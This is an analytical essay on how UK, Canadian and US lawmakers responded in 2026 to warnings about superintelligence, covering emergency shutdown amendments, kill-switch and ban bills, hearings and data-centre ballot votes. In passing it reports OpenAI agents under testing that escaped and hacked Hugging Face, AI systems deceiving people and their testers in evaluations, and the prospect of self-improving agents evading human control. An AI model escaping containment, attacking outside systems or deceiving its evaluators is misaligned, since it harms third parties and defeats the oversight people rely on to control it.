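Both debates put the warning on the public record but required no decision. They were "questions for short debate", in which peers speak and a minister replies, but nobody votes.

The government's replies differed more in tone than in substance. According to Westminster Brief, it said on 26 January that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether it was achievable. Eight days later, the minister Lord Leong told peers that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security (Hansard). Both replies cited the work of the AI Security Institute.

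*UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports that Baroness Lloyd rejected a proposed moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI. Her argument has some merit, since a country with no AI industry has little influence over how others build the technology. But being good at deploying AI wouldn't protect Britain from an uncontrolled system that someone else had built.

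The Spectator column *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026) dismissed the peers' effort as absurd and compared them to Caligula, the Roman emperor who declared war on the sea. The columnist doubted that any government could halt the advance of AI. This is a strong objection to a purely British ban, but a weaker one to Lord Hunt's proposal for an international moratorium.

### An amendment that never got a vote

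British MPs came closer to a binding rule in March, when Alex Sobel tabled amendment NC12, which he had drafted with ControlAI's input, to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment would have allowed ministers to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, sets three conditions for an emergency:

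1. Something has compromised an important computer network.
2. An AI system has caused this or contributed to it.
3. The result poses a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

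NC12 would have left a large gap in dealing with loss of control, because it covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a similar escape from a British laboratory might not have counted as an emergency. Ministers also couldn't have used the power on a data centre abroad. The amendment would have been an emergency measure rather than a limit on development, since it didn't restrict what companies may build.

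Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent co-sponsored NC12, but it was never put to a vote. On 16 June MPs rejected all three of the other amendments they voted on, the closest by 84 votes, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They then passed the bill without a formal vote. Nobody knows how many MPs would have supported NC12, but it would probably have lost, given what happened to the other three.

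The bill then went to the House of Lords. By late August, two peers had proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of its definitions to find out whether the bill covered systems such as chatbots at all, according to a list of amendments from UK Parliament. Even the bill's existing measures may not fully take effect until 2029, according to a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons. In September the government said a ban on superintelligence was not the right approach.

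### Hearings in Canada

Canadian lawmakers have held several hearings on the risks of superintelligence. lgonza and a co-author credit the hearings to ControlAI's briefings in Canada, but their comparison doesn't show whether the hearings would have happened anyway.

The hearings don't seem to have led to any bill to limit AI development. Getting a hearing is much easier than getting a law, because a committee can listen to witnesses without agreeing to act. A Canadian ban would also achieve little by itself, which is presumably why ControlAI asks Canada to negotiate an international prohibition.

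### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon's resignation made extinction risk a major subject in Washington within a week. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September 2026, gave up his Anthropic shares and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported his warning. That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

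Many people had given similar warnings before. This one may have had more effect because it came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, which gave lawmakers a real example to worry about. It also came eight weeks before an election, from someone who had given up money to speak. We can't tell which of these mattered most.

Politicians responded quickly. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that about half of House Democrats (107) asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards.

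Johnson controlled the House timetable, and only four working days remained before members left to campaign. He warned that emergency legislation would make the US lose the race with China, and proposed that Congress sit down with AI executives instead. He described this as a "partnership" (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Yet Solender reports that Johnson planned to use some of those four days on a narrow bill about data centres, so he could find time for an AI bill when he wanted to.

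### What the American bills would do

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar is the clearest attempt to turn the warnings into limits on development. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison, according to the Associated Press's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

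The bill's definitions are broad. It counts an AI system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive ability or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A narrower system that was good enough at designing viruses might qualify. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. Researchers have caught AI systems deceiving people in tests, so the bill, read strictly, might ban products on sale now. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, which suggests he intends something narrower.

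Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. But even some people who fear superintelligence did not endorse it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

The "kill switch" bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is much less demanding. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Companies could still build more capable systems, so the bill doesn't limit development either. It was also easier for Republicans to support. After Coxon's warning, Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish", and he presumably saw no conflict between that and requiring an off switch.

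Neither bill seems to have come to a vote by early December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches are still waiting in committee. Bipartisan Senate talks on testing for catastrophic dangers had stalled by the end of September. OpenAI supported those talks, but Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry regulate itself.

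### The September hearings

Two hearings in late September dealt directly with slowing AI development. On 23 September, members of Congress examined whether the United States and China could make a binding, verifiable agreement on catastrophic AI risks. Representative Ro Khanna had already asked three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI) to join American laboratories in slowing down. None replied by his 22 September deadline, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Their silence is weak evidence of what China would accept, because private companies can't negotiate a treaty and had little reason to answer a foreign politician.

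Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guesses there is about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. He fears that people would then depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing.

Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and for a limit that a government might be able to measure. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power on AI research and development. He suggested cutting this to something like 10% and using the rest for safety research and serving customers. This would slow them down without requiring anyone to define superintelligence. The companies might try to relabel research as something else, so inspectors would need to see what each computer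 was doing.

Congress doesn't seem to have acted on this proposal. On 1 December, a Republican-led subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing on how AI is "improving American lives and advancing discovery" (*Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). The majority party chooses the topics of most hearings, so warnings can be common in the news without being on a committee's agenda.

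### What Trump said

President Trump's tone changed several times in the autumn of 2026, but he never supported a limit on AI development. On 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A week later, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

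In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, November 2026).

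Trump might therefore sign a modest bill on testing or kill switches, but a ban on superintelligence seems very unlikely while he is president. His remark at the United Nations also shows that awareness doesn't have to lead to caution. He and Sanders have both heard that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but Sanders wants to ban it and Trump wants to get it first.

### After the midterms

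The Democrats' victory on 3 November removed one obstacle, because their leaders will decide what comes to a vote once the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. AI safety also became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper asked the two candidates, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for their plans and suggested that the Senate "consider banning Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems make themselves or their successors more capable (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

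Van Hollen replied that key legislation should prohibit recursive self-improvement that could allow AI agents to evade human control, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). He also wants independent evaluations of the leading AI companies. Schumer's spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI's risks that would keep America at the forefront of innovation, and didn't mention a prohibition. *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego also wants to ban AI that trains itself and to reach an arms-control-style agreement with China and Russia.

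In September, the main proposal to stop a kind of AI development came from Sanders, on the left of the Senate. By late November, a candidate for majority leader was proposing a narrower version. This shift is the best evidence so far that awareness can lead towards limits. The warnings are a plausible reason for it, though the candidate was trying to unseat Schumer and so also had an incentive to promise bolder action.

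Passing such a law would still be difficult. Hickenlooper's letter says the Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so even if all 56 Democrats voted for the bill, at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House.

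The election result also doesn't show that voters wanted limits on superintelligence. Sanders says AI became a major campaign issue nationwide, but voters could have been thinking about jobs or electricity bills. In his own letter, Hickenlooper mentions careers, energy bills and farmers' water before the risk of catastrophe.

Other AI issues will compete for the new majority's time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists plans to investigate subjects from surveillance to the chipmaker Nvidia. In the House, two Democrats and Moran are launching a caucus on AI safety. One of the Democrats, George Whitesides, says doing nothing and banning AI altogether are not the only options, so the caucus seems more likely to support testing than a ban on superintelligence.

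### Voters did restrict data centres

On the day of the midterms, many towns and counties voted to restrict AI infrastructure. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

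Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026). Some may also have feared superintelligence, but a ballot doesn't record why someone voted. The results are therefore very weak evidence of public support for limiting what AI companies may build.

The local votes are much better evidence of how concern becomes law. People could see the building site and expected to pay for it through their bills. The ballot put the question directly to them, so no party leader could keep it off the agenda. A simple majority was enough, and a town doesn't have to worry much about losing a race with China. None of these conditions applies to superintelligence. Its worst effects are hypothetical, and voters don't see their electricity bills rise when a model gets better at deceiving its testers.

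The votes could slow AI development slightly by accident, because training advanced systems takes a lot of computing power. But a company can usually build somewhere else, and if the votes only move data centres to other places, residents may get what they wanted without any effect on the risk of losing control of AI.

### Why hasn't Congress acted?

Low salience explains a good deal. Johnson found time for a data centre bill but not for one on loss of control, as we would expect if lawmakers were responding to the worries that decide votes. This pattern may continue under the Democrats. Representative Greg Landsman said in September that regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with fixing the deficit. In December he was planning a large bill on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to Broadband Breakfast. But salience can't explain everything, since legislatures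 often pass technical laws that few voters care about.

Competition with China is the reason Johnson and Trump gave most often. It is a serious objection to an American pause, because a rival could use the time to catch up, but a weaker one to a treaty that covers both countries. Yet Trump also dismissed global control as a scheme. Amodei says he would be open to a verifiable and "truly global" pause, but thinks this is unlikely. Competition with China therefore probably explains much of the opposition to acting alone, but not the lack of effort to reach an agreement.

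Election spending by AI companies and investors is harder to assess. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that supports light regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others. Anthropic has since given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, so not all of the spending is against regulation. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," wrote Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative who thinks technology money has captured lawmakers.

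He could be right, because money can influence lawmakers without changing any votes if they stay quiet to avoid a well-funded opponent. Researchers would normally compare how lawmakers who received help voted with how the others voted, but Congress has held few if any relevant votes. British law limits campaign spending far more tightly, and Britain hasn't limited AI development either, which suggests that a legislature can fail to act even without much election money.

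Committee jurisdiction is a nuisance because AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so many committees have a claim to it. Kokotajlo gave his warning about superintelligence to the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. Senator Ben Ray Luján wants a single Senate committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), as do Gallego and Hickenlooper. Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin prefer a joint committee of both chambers, which Slotkin would model on the committee that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946.

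A special committee might help, but it could also become a substitute for action. Schumer ran a special process on AI in the Senate, which produced a list of priorities in 2024 and no limits on development. Some House members dislike the idea because a new committee could take subjects away from their own. Committee jurisdiction seems to delay bills that leaders want, but it doesn't explain why leaders don't want others.

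Honest disagreement about the risk is probably the main reason there is no majority for a ban. Some lawmakers think Coxon is wrong, and others accept some danger but doubt that a ban would work or do more good than harm. Experts disagree about the same questions, so these lawmakers aren't necessarily ignorant or under pressure from companies. But disagreement about extinction doesn't adequately explain why milder rules haven't passed, because someone can think extinction is very unlikely and still want a company to be able to switch off its own agents when they attack another firm.

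The Republican leaders' choices seem to have mattered most for these milder rules. The new Congress will partly test this, because the leaders will change while China, the AI industry's money and, at first, the committees stay much the same. If a bill on testing or kill switches quickly gets a vote, the old leadership was probably the main obstacle. If the Democrats hold hearings for a year and vote only on bills about electricity, low salience would be a better explanation.
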